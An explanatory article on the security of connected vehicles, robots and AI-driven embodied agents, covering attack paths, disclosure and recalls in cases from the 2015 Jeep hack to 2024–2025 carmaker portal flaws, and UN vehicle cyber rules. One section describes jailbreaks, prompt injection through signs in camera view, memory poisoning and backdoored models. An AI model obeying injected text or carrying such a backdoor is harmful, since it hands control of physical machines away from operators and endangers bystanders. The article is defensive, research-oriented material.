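# Security and operator control of AI agents that act on physical systems

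## How a connected machine is controlled and where an attacker can enter

A connected machine is a vehicle, robot or piece of industrial equipment that takes commands over a network. Examples include delivery robots, many new cars, city buses and the switchgear in electrical substations. Some of these machines follow fixed programs. Others, which researchers call embodied agents, run an AI model that senses the surroundings and picks the next action. The operator is the person or organisation entitled to direct the machine in use, such as a driver, a fleet company or a grid control room. Security researchers study how someone other than the operator could direct or disable a machine. Operator control is a broader topic because an operator can also lose control of a machine without an attack.

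Hardware varies considerably between connected machines, but a command takes much the same route from a person's finger to a motor in all of them. A car is a convenient example.

### The path of a stop command

Suppose a dispatcher at a shuttle company presses "stop" in an app. The phone sends the order to the maker's servers, known as the back end, which look up the vehicle and forward the order over a mobile network. In the vehicle, a small computer with a modem, called the telematics unit, receives and checks the order. A gateway then passes it to the internal network, where it reaches the control unit for the brakes. A control unit is a small computer that runs one function of the vehicle. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly this layout for ordinary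 connected cars, which it says carry hundreds of control units. Gaining unauthorised control along this route without touching the vehicle is called a remote compromise.

The phone is the first place an attacker can enter. A thief who has the dispatcher's password can press the same button, then change the password to lock the dispatcher out. Malicious software on the phone can do the same. *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025) lists the app and the phone's operating system among the weak points, and says that vendors in a hurry often release car apps without the necessary security. Wang and colleagues found apps that tied a command only to the vehicle's identification number and added no encryption, which could let someone record a message and send it again.

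The back end must check who the user is (authentication) and whether that user may command this particular machine (authorisation). If it only authenticates users, any customer with a valid login can stop a stranger's shuttle. An intruder on the servers or a dishonest employee could also send a false stop command or discard a genuine one, and an ordinary outage could cause a genuine one to be lost. The back end has a wider reach than the phone because one set of servers communicates with every vehicle in the fleet.

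Testers also find the most flaws in cloud platforms. Wang and colleagues confirmed 649 exploitable flaws on real vehicles, 592 of them from eight contests in China that covered 48 cars. Cloud platforms accounted for 37.8 per cent of the flaws. Authorisation flaws were the most common type, at 36.4 per cent, though this category includes weak passwords as well as missing checks. Each contest lasted about fifteen days and the contestants had no technical documents, so these shares favour flaws that skilled outsiders can find quickly, and criminals may well prefer others.

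On the mobile network, blocking a command is easier than forging one. Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan (2025), in *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars*, put a Tesla Model 3 and a Cybertruck in a radio-shielded tent with their own network equipment. They found that a false base station, a transmitter that imitates a phone company's mast, could draw a car off its real network and degrade its contact with the back end without the driver noticing. Unlike a smartphone user, a car's owner mostly cannot change carrier or turn off mobile data, because the maker fixes how the car chooses its network. The tests did not cover the modem's own software, so they tell us much more about blocking real commands than about forging false ones. To forge a command, an attacker would still need a message that the telematics unit accepts as coming from the back end.

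Whoever controls the telematics unit can skip that check. The infotainment system, which runs the touchscreen, the Bluetooth link and often an app store, has no part in the stop command, yet it contained 32.0 per cent of all the flaws that Wang and colleagues found. The gateway is meant to isolate it. In the generic design in *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (2024), the gateway handles all traffic with the internal network and denies applications direct access. If the gateway itself has a flaw, that isolation fails. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker then moves from the infotainment unit through the gateway and issues false commands to the brakes or the steering.

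The internal network is usually a CAN bus, a pair of wires that all the control units share. *CAIBA* (Wagner, Basels and colleagues, 2025) notes that it was developed in the 1980s for cars with no outside connection, and that security was not a design goal. Every unit receives every message. Each message has a field for the type of data but none for the sender (*A Survey and Comparative Analysis of Security Properties of CAN Authentication Protocols*), so the brake unit cannot determine whether a stop command came from the gateway or from a hijacked radio. Any attached unit can also block another's message by corrupting it, because a 0 on these wires always overwrites a 1.

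Carmakers are now adopting a partial remedy, an industry standard called AUTOSAR SecOC. The sender adds a short code to each message, 28 bits for instance, computed with a secret key that all the control units share. This stops an attacker who attaches a device to the wires, but not one who has taken over a control unit, because that unit also holds the key. Digital signatures would solve this, since only the true sender can make one, but they take up at least 32 bytes and a basic CAN message holds eight. Wagner and colleagues propose a method that fits in the available space. The sender combines the shared-key code with a second code made from its own key, and a dedicated device on the bus removes the second code while the message is still on the wire. If an impostor sent the message, what remains fails the receivers' check. Their prototype works, but the method is still some way from use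 in a fleet of cars.

The brake control unit is the last point on the path. An attacker who could install a forged over-the-air update there (software delivered wirelessly, without a workshop visit) would not need the rest of the path. This seems to be rare, since forged updates account for two of the 649 flaws. A leaking brake line will also prevent a true stop, even without an attacker.

Robots and power equipment have other names for the parts. Many robots use middleware such as ROS, the Robot Operating System, to pass messages between programs. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides both robots and self-driving cars into the same four layers: sensors and motors at the bottom, then operating systems and middleware, then the software that makes decisions, then the cloud.

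### An AI model on the same path

Three kinds of model appear in these machines. A language model takes text and answers in text. A vision-language model also takes images but still answers in text. A vision-language-action model turns images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots built on such models, reports that language and vision-language models usually do the planning while other software works out the motion, whereas a vision-language-action model does both.

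Gong and colleagues write the planning step, slightly simplified here, as

p = G(u, o)

where u is the operator's instruction, o is everything the robot has observed so far, and p is the plan. Both u and o go into the same function G. That is what makes these robots flexible, and it is also the root of the trouble, because when G is a language model nothing in the formula keeps the words of a person entitled to give orders apart from words that happened to be in view. On the older path an attacker had to produce a well-formed command. Here a sentence in the right place may be enough.

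When the dispatcher can tell a delivery robot to "stop at the next corner," the microphone or text box becomes the first new entry point. Someone else can use the same channel, and can jailbreak the model by wording a request so that it does what it was trained to refuse. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a jailbreak to matter physically: the model has to accept the request, the plan has to serve the attacker's aim, and the machine has to be able to carry out the plan. Many experiments measure only the first condition and so overstate the danger.

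An attacker can also enter through text in the camera's view, such as a printed sign whose words the model wrongly treats as an instruction. This is prompt injection, the general name for text from a third party that a model takes for an order. It can happen even when the camera works perfectly. Liu and colleagues point out that a filter for malicious wording does not prevent it, since "turn left" is a harmless sentence. The robot needs a rule about which sources may change its goal.

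Some agents store past conversations, retrieved documents or notes on earlier tasks and consult them later. If an attacker plants a false entry in this memory, it can keep influencing new tasks after the attacker has left.

An attacker can also enter through the model file, by tampering with the training data or with a model that the robot's maker downloads. Either method can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen word or object triggers. Good results on ordinary tasks are not evidence against a backdoor, because attackers design backdoors to leave that performance intact.

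Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) generalise from this in *Safety in Embodied AI*, arguing that each added capability brings its own weaknesses. The systems range from a face-recognition lock, which an attacker can deceive only through its sensor, to robots with memory and tools. Added capabilities surely do create more entry points, but this doesn't establish how hard each one is to use. A designer can also route some commands around the model. For example, a misleading sign cannot override a stop button wired directly to the motor controller.

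### Attack surface, method and harm

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *attack surface* as all the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Liu and colleagues use a narrower definition that is more useful for comparing cases. They define an attack surface as the first boundary at which an attacker can make a system's data untrustworthy. A machine has many such boundaries, which they group into twelve kinds, and a given attack enters at one of them.

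The entry point is separate from the method of attack and the harm. For example, a robot could turn the wrong way and hit someone after an attack through any of several entry points. If it followed a misleading sign that its camera read correctly, the attack entered through the scene. If a bright light corrupted the picture, the attack entered through the sensor. If somebody trained the behaviour into the model months earlier, the attack entered through the model file, even if an object in the street triggered the behaviour. The distinction helps engineers choose a defence, because a better camera would not stop the robot from following the sign, and a rule about who may give orders would not protect the camera from the light.

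The scheme has a weakness, which its authors acknowledge. When one neural network handles perception, planning and movement, there are no clear boundaries between these functions, so the sorting becomes a matter of judgement.

### Security and safety

Security concerns deliberate attacks, while safety, in the traditional sense, concerns accidents and faults. Feng and colleagues note that Chinese has a single word for both, and they argue that in embodied AI the consequences often converge. For example, a laser pulse aimed at a self-driving car's range sensor can produce the same phantom reading, and the same crash, as an unlucky reflection. The causes still have to be handled differently, because an engineer can estimate how often a part wears out and build in a margin, but an attacker can wait for the worst moment and repeat whatever worked.

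*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, makes cyber security a condition of approval for new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. Makers must assess a vehicle's own parts and its interactions with outside systems. The regulation defines a threat as "a potential cause of an unwanted incident", without mentioning intent. *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars*, a guide to the regulation by the security company Trend Micro, counts seven headings in the annex of threats that makers have to consider, including back-end servers and human error.

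### Four ways to lose control

An attacker may command the machine by inserting false orders somewhere between the app and the brakes. The machine then carries them out as though they came from the operator.

An attacker may also mislead the machine's AI. A sign or a note stored in its memory could make the machine do the wrong thing even when nobody has broken in, the operator's login is safe and the servers work normally.

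The maker, or another party with lawful access, may switch the machine off. The maker generally owns the servers that carry remote commands and updates, and its shutdown order passes every authentication and authorisation check on the way to the vehicle, so there is no security flaw to repair. The maker could immobilise a paying customer's car in the same way as a stolen one, and the safeguard against this is a contract or a law.

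Finally, the link that the machine depends on may fail, for example because of jamming or a power cut. Some driverless vehicles need remote assistance, in which distant staff advise or direct a vehicle that cannot proceed alone. If the network goes down, the vehicle may halt in its lane, pull over, or carry on, depending on what its designers chose.

These situations overlap in practice. An intruder on the maker's servers sends orders that look exactly like the maker's own, and in several of the situations the operator at first sees the same thing, a machine that does not respond. They need very different remedies. A software patch can fix the flaw that let an intruder in, but it does not help an operator whose supplier has decided to turn the fleet off.

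### How flaws become public

Researchers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report it privately to the maker and publish after a fix or a deadline. A known flaw may also receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier made of a year and a serial number, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The number doesn't indicate severity, and flaws in a maker's own servers often never get one. Researchers can need more than one attempt to find the right recipient for a report. When Bitsikas and colleagues reported their results to Tesla, the company replied that some of the problems might lie in components from its modem suppliers, so the researchers also wrote to Quectel and Qualcomm. Both suppliers acknowledged the report and said they would investigate. Cars from other makers that use the same components may have the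 same weaknesses.

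## The Jeep Cherokee, 2015: remote takeover of a moving car and the recall

In July 2015 two American security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while a journalist was driving it at 70 mph. The maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days. This was the first time a carmaker had issued a recall to patch a cybersecurity problem, according to an Associated Press report cited in UC San Diego's *Five Years On, Car Hacking Research Still Triggering Alarms* (2015). For the previous five years, carmakers and other critics had doubted that anyone could reach a car's brakes without first getting into the car.

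### The argument about physical access

In 2010 Karl Koscher and colleagues, from the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, connected a computer to the internal network of an ordinary family car. They could stop the engine and apply or release individual brakes, regardless of what the driver did with the pedal. Critics pointed out that anyone with that access could just cut the brake lines. The researchers thought this was fair, so they looked for a way to break in from outside the car.

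Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues took over the same model of car by four kinds of route, each of which gave them full control (*Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, 2011). A doctored song on a CD played normally on a PC but sent messages to the CAN bus when played in the car. The device that mechanics plug into a car to diagnose faults accepted commands from anyone on the workshop's Wi-Fi, and once infected it could infect every car it was plugged into. Over Bluetooth, an attacker could get in through a malicious app on the driver's phone. Without access to the phone, an attacker could guess the pairing code, because the car responded to pairing requests that the driver had not started. Guessing took about ten hours on average, with the car running.

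The last route was a phone call to the car. Its telematics unit turned audio tones into data, using modem software from a supplier. That software could deliver up to 1,024 bytes at a time, but the code that received the data was written for messages no longer than about 100 bytes. A longer message overflowed the memory set aside for it, and an attacker could make the unit run the excess as a program. The attacker could do this before the unit checked who was calling. The unit hung up on callers who failed to identify themselves in time, but a bug in the identity check occasionally let it accept a wrong answer, so a caller who kept trying eventually got through.

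To show what this allowed, the team sent one command over the internet to two cars more than 1,000 miles apart, and both cars chimed. They also unlocked a car remotely and started it without its key, and an accomplice drove it back and forth.

Checkoway and colleagues noticed that nearly all the flaws were at the boundaries between code written by different companies. Carmakers bought software much as they bought mechanical parts: they wrote a specification and accepted the finished component, often without access to the source code. Each component could pass its own tests even if the combination was unsafe. The same pattern later appeared in the Jeep's radio.

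The public took little notice of any of this, partly because no brand was named. In spring 2010, the researchers privately reported the flaws to the maker and to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They gave their attack code only to the maker and taped over the car's logos when they demonstrated the attack on television. Even Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, thought the car was a Chevrolet Malibu. It was a Chevrolet Impala, made by General Motors, according to a September 2015 Wired article that Zeus News reproduces.

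General Motors needed nearly five years to protect these cars fully. In 2011 it had the carrier, Verizon, block connections from the cars to any server but its own. But about one restart in ten or twelve left the car registered on the network in a way that escaped the block, and the researchers took over the Impala again for television programmes in 2012 and 2014. From November 2014 the company sent a patch over the mobile network to millions of vehicles. This surprised the researchers, who had believed that only a dealer could update the cars. The company's head of product cybersecurity told Wired that in 2010 the company had not been organised to deal with such a problem.

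### From the mobile network to the brakes

Miller and Valasek had faced the same criticism. In 2013, using laptops wired to the cars, they jerked the wheel of a Toyota Prius and disabled the brakes of a Ford Escape (WGBH, 2015). Toyota replied that it believed its systems were secure and that the industry focused on preventing wireless attacks from outside the vehicle. They then compared the designs of many models to find one where a remote attack looked feasible. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee had many wireless links, a simple internal network and several driving functions under computer control, and it was within their budget.

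The weakness was in the head unit, the Jeep's infotainment computer, which Fiat Chrysler sold under the name Uconnect. Programs inside the unit communicated through a messaging service. Such a service normally has no reason to accept messages from outside, but this one also listened on the car's Wi-Fi and mobile connections, and it did not authenticate senders. One of its built-in functions ran any command it received. Valasek and Miller also found a more conventional bug in the service, but they didn't need it. FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American arm, gave the regulator an account consistent with theirs. It said that a port had been left open unintentionally, that the port accepted commands from unauthenticated sources, and that the radio's firewall let external devices through by default.

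The open service was dangerous because strangers could reach it. Sprint, the car's carrier, let any device on its network contact any other, anywhere in the country, and Valasek in Pittsburgh reached the Jeep in St Louis. The researchers had expected Sprint to block such connections and had bought miniature base stations to get around the restriction. An attacker still had to be on Sprint's network, since the car did not accept connections from the wider internet. The paper notes that an infected car could have searched for other cars and infected them, because the driver did not have to click on anything or accept a connection. The researchers did not build such a worm and asked readers not to.

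At this point Miller and Valasek controlled the head unit but not the car, because the head unit's main processor could not send messages on the Jeep's CAN buses. A second chip beside it could send messages on both buses, including the one that served the brakes, steering and transmission. The main processor could install new software on this chip, which did not check for the maker's digital signature. They therefore replaced the chip's software with a version that passed on messages of their choosing. This took several weeks to work out and was the most laborious part of the project.

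The Jeep had a barrier between its radio and its brakes, but it failed because the computer on the exposed side could rewrite it. Once past the barrier, attackers could send forged messages because the CAN bus does not check who sent them.

### What they could control, and at what speed

The researchers had only patchy control of the Jeep, and how much they had depended heavily on its speed. News reports often gave the impression that they could drive it like a toy car.

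| Function | When the researchers could use it |
|---|---|
| Radio, fan, display, location tracking | Whenever they controlled the head unit |
| Door locks, turn signals, rev counter | With ordinary CAN messages, which have no speed limit |
| Transmission | Demonstrated on the highway, at about 70 mph |
| Stopping the engine, disabling the brakes | Only at low speed |
| Steering | Only at low speed, and in July 2015 only in reverse |

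The low-speed limit comes from a safety feature. Stopping the engine and disabling the brakes relied on diagnostic messages, which mechanics use for tests and repairs. The brake pedal doesn't work while a mechanic bleeds the brakes, for example. According to Valasek and Miller, most control units ignore diagnostic messages once the car exceeds about 5 to 10 mph.

Steering was even harder to control. The Jeep's parking assistant turns the wheel by sending ordinary messages, which the researchers could imitate. But the real parking unit kept sending its own messages, and the system shut itself off when the two conflicted. The brake unit responded to false collision warnings in the same way. The Prius had much weaker protection and followed whichever message arrived more often. To steer the Jeep properly, the researchers had to silence the real parking unit with a diagnostic message, so the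 speed limit on diagnostic messages applied again.

Andy Greenberg, the Wired journalist driving the Jeep, still had his steering and brakes when the transmission cut out at 70 mph, but the accelerator no longer worked. The danger was that the Jeep slowed to a crawl among fast traffic. In his article, he describes rolling down an exit ramp and restoring the transmission by turning the ignition off and on. He lost the brakes later, at low speed. ITS International's *Hackers remotely control Jeep* (2015) quotes him as saying that he pumped the pedal while the car slid into a ditch.

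A year later, Miller and Valasek got past the speed restriction on their attack. Fierce Electronics' *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking* reports that they turned the steering wheel 90 degrees at 60 mph. They used a laptop plugged into the Jeep, so the experiment did not provide a new way in, but it shows how much damage a remote intruder could have done.

### From private report to recall

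Fiat Chrysler knew about the open port well before Miller and Valasek reported it. According to FCA US, an outside firm it had allowed to test the system found the weakness in January 2014. The researchers privately disclosed the exposed service to the company in October 2014. In March 2015 they added that they could reprogram the second chip and send arbitrary CAN messages, and said they would present the work at two security conferences in August. In May they told the company that the service was reachable over the mobile network as well as Wi-Fi.

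Fiat Chrysler released a patch on 16 July 2015, with little publicity. Owners had to install it from a USB stick or take the car to a dealer. NHTSA received the researchers' report on 20 July, and Wired published Greenberg's article the next day. Sprint blocked the port across its network on 23 July, according to Fiat Chrysler, or 24 July, according to Valasek and Miller. Fiat Chrysler filed its recall report with NHTSA on 23 July and announced the recall the next day. NHTSA numbered the recall 15V-461 and opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

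The carrier's block immediately protected most cars without any action by their owners. But according to NHTSA's description of the recall, reproduced in Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Chrysler (fca Us, Llc)*, the block might not cover every vehicle and did not address other means of access. An attacker nearby could still have got in over Wi-Fi or with a private base station. NHTSA's *ODI Resume*, which closed the inquiry, records that short-range wireless weaknesses were blocked on 27 July and that outside testers found further flaws, which Sprint or software updates then fixed.

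Getting the new software into the cars took much longer. Fiat Chrysler reported in October 2015 that it had fixed 537,305 of them, or 38 per cent. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) put the figure at 80 per cent by July 2016, which left about 280,000 cars without the fix a year after the article. By July 2017 the company had repaired 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles, or nearly 99 per cent, according to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

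No attacker is known to have used the flaw. When NHTSA opened its inquiry, it listed no crashes or injuries, only the researchers' demonstration. It later identified 30 complaints or field reports alleging theft, but these are weak evidence of a network attack because thieves have many other ways into a car.

Miller thought the publicity made the difference. He told Wired that he and Valasek had chosen a big public demonstration because the academics' quieter approach "didn't have the impact we wanted to have." The timing is considerable evidence for his view. The patch came eighteen months after the first warning inside Fiat Chrysler, while the network block and the recall came within three days of the article. General Motors, which never faced that pressure, took nearly five years to fix its vehicles.

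Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego half of the earlier project, defended the decision to stay quiet in 2010. He argued that regulators, carmakers and suppliers were all new to the problem, and that publishing might have helped criminals rebuild the attack while General Motors had no way to protect drivers. He seems right about 2010, since even the company's first attempts at a fix failed. By 2015 Savage had changed his practice, and his group named every company involved when it revealed an attack on an internet-connected device that drivers plug into the dashboard for insurance. He said carmakers now had the knowledge and what remained was "a question of resources and will."

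### Fiat Chrysler's objections and the size of the recall

In its recall report, Fiat Chrysler (FCA US) wrote that it had not determined that the weakness was a defect in the legal sense, and that it was recalling the cars to protect its customers. It added that the attack had required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code.

This accurately describes the research but is misleading about the risk. Miller and Valasek, both very skilled, needed a Jeep of their own to take apart and months of work. Once they had finished, though, the attack worked on a car they had never touched. They stress in their paper that the target needed no modification and that neither attacker nor driver had to do anything physical to it. They also called running their own code on the head unit "trivial", although reprogramming the second chip was not. An attacker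 would have to do the work only once and could then use the attack on hundreds of thousands of cars. Someone could also have bought or stolen the finished code.

The company's recall announcement also pointed out that unauthorised remote manipulation of a vehicle is a crime. Miller and Valasek had bought their Jeep, and Greenberg had agreed to drive it, so the takeover itself was authorised, although the other drivers on the highway had not consented. Their scan of the network, in which they contacted thousands of strangers' cars to see which ones responded, is a less clear case. They say that they did not exploit any of these cars, and in their paper they tell readers not to interact with a vehicle without the owner's permission. A criminal law gives victims some recourse after an attack, but it does not close the open port.

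The scan also produced an estimate of how many cars were vulnerable, which turned out to be far too low. The researchers borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and catches some more. If few of the second catch have marks, the lake must hold many fish. In one session the researchers found 2,695 cars and came across 21 of them twice. The formula they used gives

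N ≈ (2,695 − 1)² / (21 − 2) ≈ 382,000

where N is the number of vulnerable cars. With a margin of about 89,000 either way, they arrived at a range of 292,000 to 471,000. The recall covered about 1.4 million.

Most of the gap probably comes from the two figures counting different things. The scan could find only cars that were switched on and connected to Sprint at that moment. The recall covered every car of the affected model years with either of two types of radio, whether or not it had ever responded on the network, because all of them had the faulty software and it could also be reached by other routes. The scan-based estimate is also likely to be too low, because the method assumes that every car is equally likely to turn up. Cars that are driven more are more likely to appear twice, and the extra duplicates lower the estimate. Valasek and Miller acknowledged that their setup did not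 quite match the formula's assumptions, and that Fiat Chrysler knew the real number.

### Tesla's ten-day fix in 2016

A carmaker that can update its cars wirelessly doesn't have to wait for owners to install a patch from a USB stick. Just after the Jeep recall, Michigan Public (2015) reported that Tesla was sending patches over the air to every Model S. Two researchers had emailed the company about flaws and explained them at a meeting.

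The closer parallel to the Jeep came in September 2016, when Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, announced that it had taken remote control of a Tesla Model S and applied the brakes while the car was moving. The researchers got in through the car's web browser after the car joined a Wi-Fi hotspot they controlled. Tesla said it sent out a fix within ten days of receiving the report.

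The update repaired the browser and introduced code signing, so that a component accepts new software only if it carries the maker's digital signature. Code signing mattered more than the browser repair because it addressed the same kind of weakness that had let Miller and Valasek rewrite the chip between the Jeep's radio and its brakes, and it would hinder an intruder who got in by some other route. But in 2017 Keen announced a new attack on a Tesla that got around the signature check, and Tesla patched that too.

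The comparison is slightly too favourable to Tesla, because Keen gave it a complete attack in a single report, whereas Fiat Chrysler learned about its problem in stages and heard only in May 2015 that the cars were reachable over the mobile network. Even then, Fiat Chrysler took two months to release a patch and another year to get it into four out of five cars.

### Where remote control of driving functions stands now

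Researchers can still take control of a moving car remotely. At the Black Hat Asia conference in April 2025, the security company PCAutomotive presented an attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf, an electric car. Its researchers entered through a flaw in the infotainment system's Bluetooth software, then set up a mobile network connection to keep their access from any distance. They could track the car's location, record conversations in the cabin and operate the doors, lights and mirrors. They could also turn the steering wheel, even while the car was moving. PCAutomotive had begun reporting the flaws to Nissan in August 2023.

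Like the Jeep attack, the Leaf attack exploited a flaw in the entertainment system, bypassed the component that should have isolated that system, and then sent messages that controlled the steering. The main difference is that someone had to be within Bluetooth range of the Leaf at the start, whereas Miller and Valasek could choose a target anywhere in the country. An attacker therefore could not have taken over thousands of Leafs without going near them. The range limit gives much less protection to a particular driver whose car is parked in the same street every night.

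Pwn2Own Automotive is a contest that pays researchers for previously unknown flaws. At the January 2026 event in Tokyo, contestants demonstrated 76 such flaws and earned just over a million dollars. Most of the targets were infotainment units and chargers for electric cars. The French company Synacktiv gained root access, the highest level of control, to a Tesla infotainment system, but the attack used a USB port and so required access to the inside of the car. None of the published results was a remote takeover of steering or brakes.

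Contestants choose targets according to the prizes and the time they have, and a full chain from the mobile network to the brakes takes far longer to build than an attack on a charger, so the contest results don't show that the driving functions are now out of reach. They are better evidence that attackers can still achieve the early stages of such a chain. The main improvement since 2015 is the separation between the infotainment system and the driving functions, though the Leaf shows that this separation is uneven. Some researchers now go through the maker's servers instead of the car's own radio links.

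### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 require

In 2015 carmakers had no specific legal duty to look for flaws like the Jeep's, but two United Nations regulations now impose one in many countries.

Regulation 155, which ties vehicle approval to cyber security, covers the maker's conduct as well as the car. A maker needs a certificate, renewed every three years, showing that it manages cyber risks during development, in production and after the cars are on the road. It has to watch for new attacks, deal with those that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe", and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation doesn't set a number of days, but a company that learned of an open port in January and released a patch in July of the following year would need to explain the delay.

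Regulation 156 requires a maker to protect software updates against tampering and keep records of which software each vehicle type uses. For wireless updates, the car must be able to return to the previous version or to a safe state if an installation fails, and the owner must receive information about the change. Accepting unsigned software, as the Jeep's second chip did, would be hard to reconcile with the duty to protect updates. But the regulation does not require makers to offer wireless updates, so a slow round of dealer visits like Fiat Chrysler's would still be lawful.

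Both regulations bind only in countries that apply them under a 1958 UN agreement on vehicle approval. The European Union has required compliance for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024, and Japan applies them too. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 rather than redesign an old model to comply.

The United States is not a party to the agreement. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, NHTSA's cyber security guidance is voluntary, and the agency's main tool is still a recall after someone has found the problem, as in 2015. China has its own mandatory standards, which apply to new vehicle types from January 2026. In Europe, cars sold before the deadlines, including the 2020 Leaf, can stay on the road without meeting the new rules.

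## Cars and home robots commanded through their makers' servers, 2024–2026

A connected machine accepts commands from its maker's servers by design, so an attacker who goes through those servers doesn't need a flaw in the machine's radio or a way past its gateway. The attacker can skip nearly all the work that Miller and Valasek did on the Jeep. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers used this route to reach cars from Kia, Subaru and a third maker, and three brands of home robot.

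### One missing check

Suppose Ana and Ben own robots from the same maker. Ana logs in to the maker's app with her own password, and the server correctly identifies her. She then changes the app's request to start her robot so that it names Ben's robot instead. The server should check whether she is allowed to command Ben's robot. If its programmers left out that check, Ben's robot starts.

In symbols, the server should carry out command c on machine m for user u only if both of these hold:

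L(u) and P(u, m, c)

A server with this flaw checks that a user has logged in properly, but never checks whether the maker's records allow that user to give a particular command to a particular machine.

This can happen even if Ben's password is strong and the encryption is sound. Testing robot B would reveal no flaw, because the robot received a genuine command from the genuine server. Ana can do the same to robots C, D and E, because the same server code handles all of them.

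Dealers and support staff need access to many machines they don't own, so makers usually give them separate websites with wider powers. The security of such a site depends on how the server checks that someone is a member of staff, and the three carmakers got that check wrong. DJI and SharkNinja, which make robot vacuums, failed to restrict a customer's credential to the customer's own machine, as in Ana's case.

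### Kia: a licence plate was enough

Rivera, Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking Kia*, found that anyone could register on Kia's dealer website and the server would treat them as a dealer. They had first examined the website and app for owners, where they had found flaws in 2023. Dealers use the dealer site to hand over a new car's online account to its buyer. With a dealer's powers, the researchers could look up a car's owner, demote that person, and make themselves the main account holder. Kia sent the owner no notice of any of this.

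The server identified each car by its vehicle identification number, which an attacker could have looked up from the licence plate through a commercial service. The researchers built a tool that took a plate and, about 30 seconds later, gave them command of the car. They never released the tool, but they filmed it working on a locked rental car. The attack worked even without an active subscription to Kia's connected service, as long as the car had the hardware.

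Rivera and colleagues list the commands that worked on each model. On nearly all Kias from the 2022 model year onward, an attacker could locate the car, lock and unlock it, start and stop the engine, and operate the horn and lights. On some models, including most recent Sportages, the attacker could also use the car's camera. On most cars from the mid-2010s, the attacker could only locate the car. The researchers say the flaw affected almost any Kia made after 2013, but they don't estimate how many cars that includes, and their table shows no working command for many versions sold between 2018 and 2021. About two years earlier, Curry and others had found flaws at more than a dozen carmakers that together exposed an estimated 15.5 million vehicles.

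The list doesn't include steering, braking or acceleration, and the researchers don't claim that the stop command worked on a moving car. The flaw gave them only the commands that Kia's service could relay, and Kia had no reason to offer its customers remote braking. Miller and Valasek could disable the Jeep's brakes because they had reached its internal network. The Kia flaw was therefore less likely than the Jeep flaw to cause a crash, but more useful to a stalker or a thief.

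The researchers reported the flaw on 11 June 2024 and sent four reminders. On 14 August, 64 days after the report, Kia replied that it had fixed the problem and was testing the fix. The researchers published in late September, after confirming that the attack no longer worked. Kia told them that nobody had used the attack maliciously.

### Subaru: a sound app and an open staff portal

Subaru's customer app checked whether a user was authorised to command a particular car. Curry had bought his mother a 2023 Impreza on condition that he could try to hack it. He tried to bypass the app's authorisation but failed (Curry and Shah, *Hacking Subaru*, 2025). He knew from other carmakers that employee websites often have wider powers than customer apps, so he and Shubham Shah looked for one at Subaru.

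Researchers found the administration portal for STARLINK, Subaru's connected-car service. Its password-reset function would set a new password for an employee's account without proof that the employee had requested it. The portal also required a second login step but enforced it only in the browser, so the server returned data without it. The researchers took over a real employee's account in November 2024.

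The portal covered essentially every internet-connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. The researchers could look up a car by licence plate, phone number, email address, or surname and postcode, and then locate, lock, unlock, start or stop it. As with Kia, they list no command for steering or braking. When they tested the takeover on a friend's car with her permission, the doors unlocked and she received no message that someone had joined her account.

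The location history was arguably more serious than the commands. Subaru stored a year of positions for each car, accurate to within five metres, and added one each time the engine started. It had about 1,600 for Curry's mother's car. Curry hadn't realised that Subaru collected the data, although the family had apparently agreed to it when they signed up for the service.

Subaru responded far faster than Kia. Curry and Shah reported the attack just before midnight on 20 November, received a reply the next morning, and could no longer reproduce it by 4 p.m., about 16 hours after their report. They say nobody had used it maliciously.

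In their closing remarks, Curry and Shah are less worried about the password bug than about how much the portal could do. They write that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up a Californian customer's billing details without setting off an alarm, because that is part of the job. The patch stopped outsiders from logging in as employees, but Curry and Shah don't report any change in what employees can see.

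### A third carmaker's dealer portal, 2025

At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2025, Eaton Zveare presented a similar attack on the platform that a major carmaker's US dealers use. In *How I hacked over 1,000 car dealerships across the US* (2025), he attributes it to two missing checks. The server didn't verify that a new user had a valid invitation or that a person creating accounts had the authority to do so. He could therefore make himself a national administrator. That account gave him access to the sales records, finances and customer data of more than 1,000 dealerships, and let him take control of any customer's car. CyberInsider, a security news site, lists remote unlocking among the consequences.

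According to CyberInsider, the platform was open only to invited users and required two-factor login. Two-factor login can stop someone who has stolen the password to an existing account, but not a stranger to whom the server will issue a new administrator account.

Zveare hasn't named the carmaker, so owners can't find out whether their cars were affected, and outsiders can't easily check his account of the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Flaws in Major Automaker's Dealership Systems Allowed Car Hacking, Personal Data Theft* only summarizes the claims he made in his talk.

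In all three cases the attackers got in through websites for staff or dealers. This fits the contest results of Wang and colleagues, in which cloud platforms and authorisation flaws also ranked first. It doesn't show that customers' apps are generally safe, because published cases reflect where researchers choose to look. Curry, for example, looked for a staff portal at Subaru because such portals had proved vulnerable before.

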